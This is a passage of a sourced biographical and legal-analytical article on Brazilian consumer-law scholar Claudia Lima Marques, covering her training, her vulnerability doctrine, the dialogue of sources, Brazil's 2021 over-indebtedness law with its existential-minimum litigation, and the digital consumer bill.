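# Claudia Lima Marques: consumer-law scholar and member of Brazil's Senate commission on artificial intelligence

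## Education, the UFRGS professorship and Brasilcon

Claudia Lima Marques is a Brazilian jurist best known for her books on consumer law. She is a full professor of private international law at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. In 2022 the Brazilian Senate appointed her to a commission of jurists on artificial intelligence, whose draft became Bill 2.338 of 2023 (the AI bill). Consumer law is clearly relevant to this work because banks, insurers, shops and online platforms use AI on their customers, and Brazilian law already determines who pays when a product or service injures a customer. Anyone drafting an AI statute has to decide whether to keep that rule for AI systems or write a different one.

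The rule is in the Consumer Defense Code (CDC), Law 8.078 of 11 September 1990. The 1988 Constitution had ordered Congress to enact such a code. Ada Pellegrini Grinover, who chaired the drafting commission, recalls in the interview volume *Movimento consumerista brasileiro* (Grinover, Nascimento and colleagues) that before the CDC, the Civil Code governed purchases and had no specific provisions for consumers. The CDC presumes that the consumer is the weaker party. It voids abusive contract terms, lets consumers withdraw from purchases made at a distance and provides for collective lawsuits. In *Consumidores y Ciudadanos*, the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung calls the resulting system solid but says slow courts still keep the law from having its full effect.

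The CDC imposes strict liability for defective products and services. An injured consumer has to show that the product or service caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. A manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the product had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party alone caused the harm. Similar rules apply to service providers, except that independent professionals such as doctors are liable only if they were at fault.

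Marques's chair is in private international law, the rules that decide which country's courts hear a cross-border private dispute and which country's law they apply. If a couple in Germany wants to adopt a child born in Brazil, these rules determine which country's law settles whether the birth mother validly consented. They also apply when a Brazilian buys from a foreign website and the goods never arrive. A Senate jurists' commission is a temporary group of legal experts whom the Senate appoints to draft or revise a bill. Its members advise but have no vote, and senators may introduce the draft, rewrite it or let it lapse.

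### Training in Brazil and Germany

Most of the dates in her career come from a CV that she filed herself on Lattes, Brazil's national database of researchers, and last updated in February 2025 (Marques 2025, *Claudia Lima Marques*). *Profª Drª Claudia Lima Marques*, in the research register BrCris, lists the same degrees, but it reproduces her own summary almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

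Marques studied law from 1981 to 1985 at UFRGS, a public university that charges no tuition. In *Gracias a la Vida* (2025), her speech accepting an honorary doctorate from Argentina's National University of Tucumán, also a free public university, she said that she was the first in her family to have such an opportunity and that it was decisive for her. She offered her own case as testimony that free public universities provide equal opportunity "in difficult times", and she thanked her UFRGS teachers by name.

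Michael Will, who directed the Europa-Institut at Saarland University, brought her to Germany and advised her to take a degree there in European integration. She wanted a grounding in private international law first. The University of Tübingen had just opened a master's programme for foreigners, and when its director asked at the admission interview why she wanted to enrol, she said she wanted to be a professor. He asked whether women could be professors. "In Brazil, yes," she answered, and he admitted her. She found no women professors at Tübingen or, later, at the Europa-Institut. Ades Teresa Sanchez y Vacas interviewed her about this period for *Trajetória profissional das professoras da Faculdade de Direito da UFRGS* (2019), a book on the women who teach at the UFRGS law school.

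Her 1987 master's thesis, under Wolfgang Knut Nörr, compared German and Brazilian law on the consent of birth parents to the adoption of a minor. The topic probably grew out of her work in the second half of 1986, when she was Will's junior assistant and researched how Brazil regulated international adoption. She then held short research posts at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg and the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law in Lausanne, followed by a year of European studies at Saarland (1987–1988). She told Sanchez y Vacas that she held two master's degrees when she applied to teach at UFRGS, counting Saarland as the second, but her CV lists Saarland as a specialisation that ended in a certificate.

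Marques later did her doctorate at Heidelberg, between 1991 and 1996, when she already had a teaching post in Porto Alegre. Her supervisor was Erik Jayme, a scholar of private international law whose idea of a "dialogue of sources" she later brought into Brazilian law. In *Research in Law*, Marques (2001) dedicated her analysis of legal research to Jayme and drew on the lectures about postmodern law that he gave at the Hague Academy of International Law in 1995. She attended the Academy's courses that year.

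Marques wrote her doctoral thesis on the principle of subsidiarity in the Hague Adoption Convention of 1993, from the perspective of German and Brazilian law. The principle sets an order of preference for where a child should live. The authorities should first try to keep the child with the family of origin. If that fails, they must give due consideration to placing the child in the home country. Only then may they approve an adoption abroad, and only if they find it to be in the child's best interests. The principle guards against a traffic in children from poorer countries to richer ones, but the child may spend the time taken by the search at home in an institution. Her comparison covered both a country that children left for adoption abroad, Brazil, and one that received them, Germany.

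According to her CV, Marques served in May 1993 as a deputy secretary at the session of the Hague Conference on Private International Law that drew up the Convention.

### From adoption to consumers

Her first recorded work on consumer law predates her doctorate. According to her CV, Marques worked at the Ministry of Justice in Brasília from 1988 to 1990, on bills for the CDC, for the Child and Adolescent Statute and on international adoption, but she told Sanchez y Vacas that she spent only about a year and a half there.

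Marques probably contributed little to the CDC. In the volume by Grinover and colleagues, Zelmo Denari, one of the drafters, lists the others as Grinover, Antonio Herman Benjamin, Daniel Roberto Fink, José Geraldo Brito Filomeno, Kazuo Watanabe and Nelson Nery Junior. The list does not include Marques, although she co-edited the book. The book presents her as rapporteur of the Senate commission that later proposed updates to the code. The two accounts are compatible, because the minister of justice sent the bill to Congress and a young lawyer on the ministry's staff could well have worked on it without belonging to the drafting commission.

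In 1992 she took a twenty-hour course on European Community consumer law under Thierry Bourgoignie at Louvain-la-Neuve in Belgium, funded by a European grant. By her own dates, she had become first vice-president of Brasilcon, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Policy and Law, in January of that year, so her interest in the subject predated the course. A former president of Brasilcon writes in *Fundamentalidade e efetividade da defesa do consumidor* that only a few specialists in Brazil knew consumer law before the 1988 Constitution.

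In July 2003 Marques gave nine seminars in French as director of studies at the Hague Academy, which holds summer courses for lawyers from around the world. The seminars covered the international adoption of minors and the international protection of consumers. She returned in 2009 to teach a course called "Protection of the Weaker Party in Private International Law", on consumers, small businesses and non-profit activities. She told Sanchez y Vacas that she was the first Brazilian woman to teach at the Academy.

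In *Gracias a la Vida*, Marques listed children and consumers among the people who need protection, along with women, older people and people with disabilities, and said that the protection of the vulnerable had been her song throughout her career. The early record supports this less than the later one does. The keywords she attached to her two theses cover adoption, parental consent, the Convention and the two legal systems, but not weakness or vulnerability. At the ministry the two subjects came together because the government was drafting both laws at once. In 2003 she taught them together, but still under separate headings. By 2009 she was using a common label, in the title of a course that left adoption out. She therefore made the link herself, at least sixteen years before the Tucumán speech, but it is hindsight as an account of what motivated her in the 1980s. The link is still reasonable,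 because a child whom adults want to adopt and a customer facing a bank are both weaker parties whom the law protects, and a rule that makes officials look for a home nearby before sending a child abroad protects someone who cannot bargain.

### The professorship

UFRGS hired her through a public competition in 1989, and she began teaching in 1990. Vivian Caminha, who placed fourth, gives the same year for the competition in her own interview with Sanchez y Vacas. Marques recalls more than fifteen candidates for what turned out to be five places. She came first at about 25, the minimum age. By her account, the second- and third-placed candidates considered suing because they thought she was too young and had no teaching experience. She disputed both points, citing a semester she had taught at a private university in Brasília, and she remembers the episode as age discrimination, not sex discrimination.

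She was promoted to full professor in 2002, after a second competition before three examiners. Her chair is in private international law, and she has taught consumer law, the field she is best known for, mostly as an optional course and to graduate students. She headed her department and coordinated the graduate programme, each more than once, and since 2017 has directed a centre for German and European studies. In *Research in Law* she describes teaching research in groups by a method she called *Sprechstunde*, the German word for a professor's consultation hour. She says the method owed much to German practice and was uncommon in Brazil.

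In the 2019 interview she said that the law school had never had a woman as dean and that she did not want the job herself. She was elected to it soon afterwards, though sources disagree on the date. The summary in her CV gives her term as 2021–2024, but a later entry in the same CV and the biographical note printed with the Tucumán speech give 2020–2024. *Um ato de "Des-Desaparecimento"* (Pereira, 2026), by Luíza Leão Soares Pereira in the UFRGS law review, places the election in 2020 in the body of the article and in 2021 in the abstract, and captions the dean's portrait 2021–2024. It also cites a 2021 university notice announcing that Marques was the first woman to take over the deanship. An election in 2020 and a term that began in 2021 would explain nearly all of these differences. No source disputes that she was the first woman in the post, and her portrait hangs among those of the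 former deans in the professors' common room.

On 27 March 2013 the German consul-general presented Marques with the Order of Merit of the Federal Republic at the law school in Porto Alegre. According to *Notícias* (2013), in the law school's graduate journal, Cadernos do Programa de Pós-Graduação em Direito/UFRGS, the award recognised her work promoting dialogue between Germany and Brazil and spreading German scholarship in Brazil and Latin America. That year, a book on private law and the protection of the vulnerable that she wrote with her UFRGS colleague Bruno Miragem took third place in the law category of the Jabuti, Brazil's best-known book prize.

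Admirers emphasize her work on the CDC above all. When the Brazilian Academy of Legal Letters welcomed her in April 2018, the speaker called her the code's great interpreter and pointed to her treatise on contracts under the CDC, which had reached 1,400 pages by its sixth edition in 2011. The legal news site Migalhas published the speech as *Cláudia Lima Marques* (2018). Because a welcoming speech is meant to praise, it is better evidence of how colleagues wish to honour her than of how often courts follow her.

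### Brasilcon and its journal

Outside the university, Marques was active in Brasilcon. Benjamin, one of the CDC's drafters and now a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, founded the institute, and judges and professors still run it together. According to her own CV, Marques was first vice-president from 1992 to 1994, head of the Rio Grande do Sul section from 1993 to 1995, secretary-general from 1995 to 1997 and national president from March 1998 to March 2000.

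The institute publishes research and takes public positions on bills and decrees. In one motion, Brasilcon (2023) criticised a decree of July 2022 that set the income an over-indebted person must be left to live on at a quarter of the minimum wage, R$303 a month, with no provision for updating it. Brasilcon called this sum paltry, said that it would not even cover a basic basket of food, and argued that it violated the Constitution. On 20 March 2024, Brasilcon (2024) urged Congress to pass a special law on insurance contracts, with rules on the questionnaires that precede a policy, the suspension of cover and the handling of claims. Both texts date from long after her presidency, so they show how the institute works rather than any decision of hers.

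Her longest-running post there is at the *Revista de Direito do Consumidor*, the institute's consumer law journal, which she has directed since 2006. According to her CV, the journal is graded A2, the second-highest grade given by CAPES, the federal agency that evaluates graduate programmes. CAPES also judges law schools partly by what their professors publish, which makes space in a well-graded journal valuable to authors. Over two decades, a director can influence which topics Brazilian consumer lawyers take up, which younger scholars are read and which foreign ideas reach readers in Portuguese. This is an inference from her position, since her CV does not describe her editorial choices.

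## Her views on weaker parties and on how laws combine

The influence of Marques's own books and articles on Brazilian law is easier to trace than that of her editing, because judges cite her writing. Her central work is the treatise *Contratos no Código de Defesa do Consumidor*, first published in 1992, with a new edition in 2025. In it and in her articles, she works out whom Brazil's consumer code protects, why some customers need more protection than others, and what a judge should do when several laws cover the same case.

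### Who counts as a consumer

Article 2 of the CDC defines a consumer as any individual or legal entity that acquires or uses a product or service as its "final recipient", but the code doesn't define that phrase. It clearly covers a family buying a sofa and excludes a shop buying sofas to resell. A factory that buys cotton to make towels is harder to classify, because it doesn't resell the cotton itself but includes its cost in the price of the towels.

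Brazilian scholars split over such cases. Marques described the two schools, finalist and maximalist, in her 1992 book and explains them again in a chapter of *Manual de Direito do Consumidor*, her textbook with Benjamin and Bessa. For the maximalists, anyone who takes goods off the market and uses them up is a consumer, even if the purpose is profit, so the towel factory qualifies. On this view, the CDC becomes a general code for the whole market, and the same firm can be a supplier in one deal and a consumer in the next. The finalists, including Marques, also require the buyer to be the last link in the economic chain. Someone who buys for resale or professional use is not a consumer, because they pass the cost on to their customers.

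Marques (2001), in *Relações de Consumo na pós-modernidade*, argued that the literal reading fails for services because a service is immaterial and someone always receives it, so every service has a final recipient. Every insurance policy, including marine insurance, would then come under the CDC, and commercial insurance law would lose its purpose. She argued that because Article 4 bases the whole system on the consumer's vulnerability, judges should read Article 2 in a way that identifies vulnerable people. She also argued that judges will set a higher level of protection if they develop the rules in disputes where the consumer really was the weaker side than if they do so in cases brought by professionals seeking better terms than commercial law already gives them.

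The main objection comes from Roberto Senise Lisboa, whose 1997 book she cites. He argues that Article 2 covers any legal entity, and that an interpreter who draws a distinction Congress did not draw is acting as a legislator. The wording favours Lisboa. Marques points out that France and Germany confine their definitions to individuals, and Brazil's Congress chose not to. The finalists can answer that companies still qualify when they buy for themselves. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court on federal statutes, has treated as consumers a firm that insured its own property against theft and a residential building that bought water for its occupants. The finalist reading therefore still gives the words "legal entity" a meaning, though a narrower one than the text suggests.

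Article 29 reaches further, treating as consumers all people exposed to advertising, standard-form contracts, debt collection and other commercial practices, even if they are not final recipients. Benjamin recalled that during the drafting this rule was originally part of Article 2, and that he suggested moving it to a later chapter to save it from a business lobby that wanted it removed. The commercial lawyer Fábio Ulhoa Coelho read it as protecting only potential consumers, who have not yet signed anything. Marques disagreed. She reasoned that if exposure in the abstract is enough for a public prosecutor to bring a collective action, the real exposure of an identified person must be enough too. But she added the condition that the person exposed must be vulnerable, which the law presumes of individuals and a company has to prove. This condition is not in the text of Article 29, so Lisboa's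 objection applies here as well.

The Superior Court of Justice was at first closer to the maximalists. *O conceito de consumidor na jurisprudência do STJ*, a study of its case law, describes a transitional period in which the justices were divided between the two readings, until the ruling in REsp 541.867 turned the court towards finalism. In that ruling, of November 2004, the court held that a shop was not the final recipient of a card company's payment services. Earlier that year, in *O conceito de consumidor direto*, Andrighi (2004), one of the court's justices, had cited Marques's treatise for the finalist position. The citation shows that the court knew her work, but not that the treatise decided the case.

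The court soon softened the rule. Under what Marques calls "deepened finalism", a business buyer that is not a final recipient can still receive the code's protection if it proves it was vulnerable in relation to the supplier. The court bases this on Article 29, much as she proposed in 2001.

Two disputes show how the test works. The Brazilian textile mill Teka bought cotton under a contract that required arbitration in Liverpool, and the arbitrators ordered it to pay. When the other side asked Brazil's Supreme Court to recognise the award, Teka argued that it was a consumer and that the CDC voids compulsory arbitration clauses. The Court rejected this argument in December 1999 because the CDC does not cover a company that imports material for its own production. An embroiderer had bought an embroidery machine to support herself and her family, under a contract that fixed which court would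 hear any claim. In August 2010 the Superior Court of Justice applied the CDC and struck out that clause.

Both buyers used their purchases in production, and both wanted to avoid a clause about where to litigate. A maximalist would protect both, and a strict finalist would protect neither. Softened finalism protects only the embroiderer, which is surely the better result, but it makes outcomes harder to predict. In 1997 the court treated farmers who bought agricultural machinery as consumers, but in 2008 it refused that status to a buyer of fertiliser. A supplier that priced a contract as an ordinary commercial deal may learn only in court that consumer law governs it.

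### What makes a consumer vulnerable

In 2001 Marques distinguished technical, legal and factual vulnerability, and she later added an informational kind. Technically vulnerable buyers lack specific knowledge about what they are buying, so they are easily misled about its qualities or usefulness. Legal vulnerability is a lack of knowledge of law, accounting or economics. The Superior Court of Justice found it in a very small firm whose insurance covered only "qualified theft", a term taken from a statute and disputed even among the courts.

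Factual vulnerability comes from the supplier's position, such as a monopoly, great economic power or control over an essential service. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who needs a car to see patients, joins a group-purchase scheme and has to accept whatever terms its administrator sets. Informational vulnerability means the consumer lacks facts that would affect the decision to buy.

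The Superior Tribunal de Justiça adopted all four kinds of vulnerability in *Recurso Especial nº 1.195.642*, a ruling of November 2012. A car dealer had sued the telephone company Embratel because its lines failed in August 2007, while it was paying for newspaper advertisements. The records showed no calls between 10 and 21 August. The dealer needed the telephones to sell cars, so it was not a final recipient, and the court then considered whether it was vulnerable. Ordering telephone lines takes no special knowledge. The dealer had spent more than R$55,000 on advertisements in 45 days, so it was hardly poor. The contract raised no difficult legal or accounting questions, and Embratel had not withheld any information. The court concluded that the CDC did not apply.

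The dealer kept its compensation of R$26,240 anyway, because the lower courts had found Embratel at fault and the Civil Code makes a party at fault pay for the damage. The classification would have mattered more if fault had been hard to prove, because the CDC imposes strict liability and allows judges to shift the burden of proof to the supplier. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça also left the list of vulnerabilities open, mentioning a buyer's dependence on the supplier as a further ground. Small firms therefore have more room to argue that they are vulnerable, and judges have more discretion.

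### Hypervulnerability

Benjamin introduced the word "hypervulnerability" at a Brasilcon conference in 2005 to describe consumers who are weaker than others, and two years later he used it in a judgment of the Superior Court of Justice. The case, REsp 586.316/MG, concerned people with coeliac disease, whom gluten makes ill. Food manufacturers wanted to avoid sanctions for labels that stated only "contains gluten". Benjamin wrote that to be different or in a minority "is not to be less of a consumer, or less of a citizen". The court refused to measure the duty to inform by what most shoppers need, and required an explicit warning that gluten harms people with the disease.

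In her Tucumán speech, Lima Marques defined hypervulnerability as an objective situation in which personal circumstances, such as youth, old age or illness, aggravate an individual consumer's vulnerability. The circumstances must be apparent or known to the supplier, so that suppliers don't have a duty they cannot meet. A lender who visits pensioners at home can see who is signing, which a shop that sells by post often cannot do.

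The category has had practical effects. In 2009 the court relied on it to recognise that intermediaries may go to court on behalf of hypervulnerable people. Marques quotes this ruling at length in *De la vulnerabilité à la 'hypervulnerabilité' du consommateur*, the outline of a lecture in French. In 2010 the court treated advanced age as aggravating the moral harm to a customer of nearly 85 who had been charged for magazine subscriptions that nobody had ordered. The category's limits are less clear. In *O conceito de consumidor hipervulnerável*, Santin (2023) had to work through the court's decisions to establish which groups the category includes. Even for children, an obvious case, Marques (2018) found in *Criança e consumo* that the court was unclear about how their vulnerability changes their legal treatment as consumers.

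European law is more cautious about such groups. Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, which Marques used as an example in the French lecture, traders should consider customers who are especially vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could foresee it. According to its preamble, however, this should not lead to different levels of consumer protection. Another concern is that labelling a whole group as vulnerable may stigmatise its members and miss people who are vulnerable only temporarily, such as after a bereavement.

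Lima Marques acknowledged in Tucumán that the notion has critics in Europe, but said her own region needs special protection for subgroups of consumers. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, has had a resolution on such subgroups since 2021.

*A proteção dispensada à pessoa idosa pelo direito consumerista* (2019), which Marques wrote with Fernanda Nunes Barbosa, contains better evidence for this reply than the speech does. It cites a 2006 survey in which 23% of older Brazilians could not read, and more than 26% of those who could read found it extremely difficult. Nearly half of older Brazilians would therefore struggle with a bank contract or be unable to read it. If reading problems are this common among older borrowers, a rule written for the average customer will fail many of them. However, the figures are old, and they support protecting people who cannot read a contract more directly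 than protecting everyone over 60.

### Vulnerability on digital platforms

Marques approached online services through an older question, whether someone who pays nothing can be a consumer. The CDC covers services supplied for remuneration. In 2001 she argued that the supplier must earn something from the service, but that the user need not be the one who pays. Her example was a factory worker's mother-in-law who is treated under a health plan that the factory pays for. The mother-in-law is a consumer, although neither she nor the worker has paid anything. The Superior Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to the internet in 2011, when it held that a free online service falls under the CDC because the provider profits indirectly.

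In its 2012 ruling on the car dealer, the court observed that digital technology gives the public far more information but also gives great power to whoever holds privileged information. It said that consumers usually have plenty of information, but that its quality is the problem, especially when the supplier controls and manipulates it. Marques took this further in a 2022 article with Guilherme Mucelin, which builds on consumer-law doctrine to examine what makes individuals vulnerable on digital platforms. She has also written with Bruno Miragem about "symbiotic" services, which are digital services built into physical goods.

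Her definition of hypervulnerability could be demanding for platforms. A shop assistant may not notice that a customer is ill, but a platform may have inferred it from the customer's searches. If a circumstance counts once the supplier knows of it, a company that profiles its users would find it harder than the shop to claim ignorance. Courts would still have to decide whether software's inference amounts to knowledge.

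### The dialogue of sources

Many of the people Marques writes about come under several laws at once. An older borrower, for example, has rights under the CDC, the Civil Code and the Elderly Statute of 2003. Lawyers traditionally settle a conflict between laws by applying only one of them: the higher law over the lower, the special over the general, or the later over the earlier.

A cross-border dispute can involve a human rights treaty, a constitution, an international convention and the codes of two countries. In his 1995 Hague lectures, Erik Jayme argued instead that these sources do not exclude one another and that the judge should coordinate them, guided by human rights. He called this a dialogue of sources.

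Marques carried the idea into domestic law. In the 2001 article, she noted that Jayme had designed his theory for private international law and that, inside Brazil, the fundamental rights in the Constitution would fill the role that human rights played in his theory. Consumer protection is one of those fundamental rights. In her view, judges should therefore apply the relevant laws together, in the way that makes this protection effective. Article 7 of the CDC supports this view, because it preserves the rights that consumers have under treaties and other statutes.

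The method became more important when Congress passed a new Civil Code in 2002. Benjamin and colleagues describe it as applying the Civil Code, a code for equals, and the CDC, a code for people who are unequal, together and coherently. In Marques's scheme, one law can supply concepts that the other uses but doesn't define, or fill gaps in the other, and each can influence how courts read the other.

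The coeliac case shows the difference, although the court did not need Jayme's phrase to decide it. A 2003 law requires food labels to state whether a product contains gluten. Under the traditional rules, a judge would ask which law is more specific and more recent. The gluten law is both, so it would displace the CDC's general duty to inform, and "contains gluten" would be enough. Under the dialogue of sources, the judge first asks whether a supplier can obey both laws. It can, because a label has room for both statements. The judge then looks for what each law leaves out. The gluten law covers the food's contents but not the danger to people with coeliac disease. The CDC's duty to inform fills that gap, so the manufacturer must print the warning as well.

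The National Confederation of the Financial System challenged the application of the CDC to banks in the Supreme Court. It relied on the constitutional rule that the financial system must be regulated by complementary laws, which need a larger majority in Congress than an ordinary statute such as the CDC. The Court rejected the challenge in June 2006. Justice Joaquim Barbosa drew on the dialogue of sources in his opinion, reasoning that banking regulation and consumer protection can govern the same facts because they deal with different aspects of them.

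Some conflicts between laws cannot be resolved by coordinating them. The Warsaw and Montreal conventions cap what airlines owe for lost luggage on international flights, while the CDC has no such cap, and a passenger cannot receive both limited and full compensation for the same suitcase. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the conventions prevail, relying on a constitutional provision about transport treaties.

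Lima Marques holds that judges should combine laws "always in favour" of the consumer's rights. The most serious objection is that, in cases between these extremes, a judge could take a longer time limit from the Civil Code and a lighter burden of proof from the CDC, creating a set of rules that Congress never enacted and no supplier could have foreseen. Lima Marques can answer that the Constitution already specifies whom to protect, so the judge is not free to favour either side. That answer establishes which side to favour, but not how many advantages a consumer may collect from different laws, or what to do when both parties are weak, as when the embroiderer sells a faulty tablecloth to a pensioner. The objection is therefore sound unless courts also explain why the rules they combine belong together.

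Judges using the dialogue of sources are also limited to rules that already exist. Marques and Barbosa used the method to test whether the CDC and the Elderly Statute together protected older borrowers. They concluded that the protection was insufficient and called on Congress to pass a bill on over-indebtedness.

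## Reforming consumer law in Brazil and across borders

Marques held the main drafting post on the Senate commission that produced the over-indebtedness bill she and Barbosa wanted Congress to pass. She probably played a much smaller part in the original CDC, as a young lawyer at the Ministry of Justice. According to her CV, from 1990 to 1991 she ran the unit that advised the governor's office of Rio Grande do Sul on bills, and she stayed there as a special adviser until October 1994.

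At the end of 2010, José Sarney, then president of the Senate, created the commission to update the CDC, with Benjamin as chair and Marques as rapporteur-general. A rapporteur-general combines the members' discussions and outside suggestions into one text and writes the report explaining it. The rapporteur has a lot of influence over the wording, but the other members have to agree.

Marques's general report is dated March 2012. The commission's Bill 281 of 2012 covered electronic commerce, and Bill 283 covered consumer credit and over-indebtedness. Klausner (2025), a Rio de Janeiro appeal judge, recounts in *Legal Protection of Brazilian Consumers in Disputes Arising from Cross-Border Consumer Transactions* that the Senate approved both. A third bill, on collective lawsuits, never became law.

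### The over-indebtedness law

Brazilian companies could already renegotiate with their creditors under court supervision, but individuals had to bargain with each lender separately or go through an insolvency procedure that sold off their assets. In *Mais atenção ao superendividamento*, Marques defined over-indebtedness as the overall inability of an individual, acting in good faith and outside any business, to pay all their present and future consumer debts. She called it a consumer's bankruptcy "without privileges" and warned that exclusion from the market could amount to "civil death".

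Law 14.181 of 1 July 2021 wrote a similar definition into the CDC and added a measure of hardship. People are over-indebted if they cannot pay their consumer debts without giving up the minimum they need to live on. Debts that someone ran up fraudulently, or to buy expensive luxuries, do not count. To prevent bad loans, the law also requires lenders to disclose the full cost of credit, assess whether the customer can repay, and refrain from pressuring customers, especially those who are old, ill or illiterate. If a lender ignores its duties to inform and assess, a judge can reduce the interest or give the borrower longer to pay.

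An over-indebted borrower can ask a judge to call all the creditors to a joint hearing, where the borrower proposes a plan to repay them within five years while keeping the protected minimum. The procedure excludes mortgages, other secured loans and rural credit. If the creditors accept the plan, the judge approves it and they can enforce it like a judgment. The plan must set a date for removing the borrower's name from the registers of bad debtors.

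A hypothetical borrower earns R$1,500 a month and owes R$30,000: R$15,000 on a payroll loan (whose instalments the lender collects directly from wages or a pension), R$12,000 on a credit card and R$3,000 to a shop. She now pays R$1,000 a month in instalments, which leaves her R$500. A 60-month plan without interest would reduce her instalments to R$500 a month and leave her R$1,000. If the creditors insisted on interest of 1% a month, she would pay about R$667 a month and repay about R$40,000 in all.

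Creditors have a reason to attend. If the shop stays away without justification, it can no longer demand payment and its late charges stop. If the amount owed is certain and the borrower knows it, the plan still binds the shop, which is paid only after the creditors who attended.

If the card company attends but refuses to agree, the borrower can ask the judge to impose a plan. The judge can review the contract and cut the interest, but must guarantee the creditor at least the principal, adjusted for inflation, within five years. The first payment is due within 180 days.

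The Brazilian law largely avoids the usual objection to debt relief, that it rewards careless borrowing at the expense of people who pay on time. It requires good faith and makes borrowers wait two years after completing one plan before they can ask for another. Unlike bankruptcy in the United States, which often cancels principal, it leaves the principal owed. *Nota Técnica nº 11/2023* (2023), from the Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat, Senacon, described the aim as a "culture of payment" in which debtors pay the smallest creditors first. Of the debtors it described, 72.5% were on the registers of bad debtors, which made it hard for them to find work. Creditors may well recover more if these debtors can get jobs.

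The law's more serious weakness is that it offers little to people who could not repay the principal in five years on any terms. President Jair Bolsonaro also vetoed an article that would have limited payroll-loan instalments to 30% of monthly pay. After the law passed, Marques joined a working group on making these cases easier to handle at the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration.

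### How much a debtor may keep

Congress left the amount of the protected minimum to the government. The July 2022 decree that Brasilcon criticised set it at R$303 a month. The prosecutors' association CONAMP filed an *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental* asking the Supreme Court to strike down the whole decree, and the public defenders' association also sued. In June 2023 a new government raised the minimum to R$600.

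The figure determines both who can use the procedure and how much creditors can take. The hypothetical borrower has R$500 left after her instalments, so she is over-indebted if the minimum is R$600 but not if it is R$303. A low minimum therefore excludes some of the people the law should help.

The decree also left payroll loans out of the calculation. If R$450 of the borrower's instalments goes to her payroll loan, under the decree she would count as having R$950 left, and she would not qualify even with the higher minimum. In Senacon's figures, 80.3% of cases involved payroll loans or other debts that lenders collected directly from a pension or salary account.

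In April 2026 the Supreme Court kept the R$600 but ruled that the calculation must include payroll loans. According to TRF6's *Informativo N. 066/2026* (2026), a bulletin from a federal appeals court, the Supreme Court reasoned that the government may set the amount by decree because the CDC leaves room for regulation and the procedure could not work without a figure. The government must, however, review the amount periodically in light of technical studies. In MPMG's *Nota Pública*, the public prosecutors of Minas Gerais said those studies should account for inflation, regional differences and the size of the debtor's family.

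The justices did not think anyone could live decently on R$600. Justice Alexandre de Moraes called the sum derisory and noted that it was below the average cost of a basic food basket in the state capitals. But he also estimated that an increase could immediately cut about 38 million people off from credit. Bezerra (2026), in *STF mantém mínimo existencial de R$ 600 para preservar acesso ao crédito*, sets out the argument that persuaded the Court: if borrowers can keep more of their income, lenders have less to collect, so they will charge poor customers more or turn them away.

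This is a reasonable concern, since people whom banks refuse may borrow on worse terms elsewhere. The size of the effect is much less certain. Moraes argued that the Court should not raise the minimum without studies, but without them it is also hard to rely on his figure of 38 million. Some loss of credit is also an intended result of the reform, because a lender that assesses customers properly will refuse loans they cannot repay. Justice Edson Fachin thought a single restrictive standard did not meet families' needs, and Justice Nunes Marques objected to treating different economic situations alike. Alexandre David Malfatti, a São Paulo appeal judge, proposed a way around this problem, telling the legal magazine *Consultor Jurídico* that R$600 is a floor, which courts can reassess for each debtor.

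*Entre normas e necessidades*, by Lula (2026), goes further and argues that amounts this low violate fundamental rights and human dignity. But raising the minimum would create another legal difficulty. If the hypothetical borrower could keep R$1,100, she could pay at most R$400 a month, or R$24,000 over five years. A judge who must guarantee creditors the full R$30,000 could not impose that plan. A decent minimum would therefore work for the poorest debtors only if Congress also allowed longer plans or partial cancellation of the debt.

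The Court published its full judgment on 14 October 2026, with the amount still at R$600. The judgment requires yearly reviews of the amount, based on studies by the National Monetary Council, which sets Brazil's credit policy. In *Ofício nº 570/2026* (2026), Procon-MPMG, the consumer protection agency of Minas Gerais, wrote to the council about revising the amount. In November the council and the Central Bank approved stricter criteria for granting loans and measures to reduce the use of revolving credit-card debt, most of them in force from July 2027. The number of over-indebted people had grown by 75% in five years, according to Grupo AMANHÃ's *BC anuncia regras para conter endividamento das famílias* (2026). The 2021 law did not stop that growth, but the increase does not measure how much worse over-indebtedness would have been without the law.

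### The digital consumer bill

Bill 281 reached the Chamber of Deputies in 2015 as Bill 3.514, the digital consumer bill. It would require online sellers to identify themselves and give an address, let customers correct mistakes before ordering, and confirm each order. It would also restrict unsolicited commercial messages. Part of the bill overlaps with existing law. A 2013 decree imposes several of these duties on online sellers, and Brazil has had a general data protection law since 2018.

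The bill's rules on cross-border purchases would make bigger changes. Under Brazil's general statute on conflicts between national laws, a contract falls under the law of the place where the person making the offer resides, which is usually the seller's country when a Brazilian orders from a foreign website. Coelho concludes that the CDC does not apply to such purchases. By 2002, when Marques published an article on foreign products and online contracts, Brazilian courts had already begun to protect consumers in cross-border cases without a special rule.

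The leading case concerned a video camera that a Brazilian bought in the United States. It stopped working properly after he returned home, so he sued Panasonic's Brazilian company, which had neither made nor sold it. The lower courts dismissed the claim. In April 2000 a divided Superior Court of Justice held the Brazilian company liable because it used the same brand, and applied the CDC to a purchase made entirely abroad. Klausner values the protection this gave consumers but criticises the courts for ignoring the statute on conflicts of laws. He is right that the legislature should settle the question, because neither buyers nor sellers can easily predict how far courts will extend liability on the basis of a shared brand.

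Under the bill, consumers could sue where they live or in another court connected with the contract. Sellers could not use a contract clause to send them to a foreign court or to arbitration. If a distance contract followed advertising or offers aimed at consumers in Brazil, Brazilian law would apply whenever it was more favourable to them. Brazilian law would also apply to package travel if the agency or operator was in Brazil.

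Klausner supports the bill but wants its travel rule brought into line with the one on distance contracts, because many carriers sell packages online from headquarters abroad. Sellers could also object that "more favourable" is vague. One country may give buyers longer to complain while another gives them a larger refund, and the seller cannot know in advance which the court will prefer. The bill's supporters can reply that a company advertising in Brazil can learn Brazilian law more easily than a customer can learn the law of every country that ships to them. That reply works well for large retailers but less well for a small foreign shop with a few Brazilian orders.

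Marques invoked the bill in 2022, during the Senate's work on AI. It was still before Congress in 2025, ten years after the Senate approved it, when Klausner called for its passage.

### International proposals and adopted texts

Marques has worked on the same problems abroad, mostly through bodies that can recommend rules but not impose them. The attempts to create binding treaties have generally stalled.

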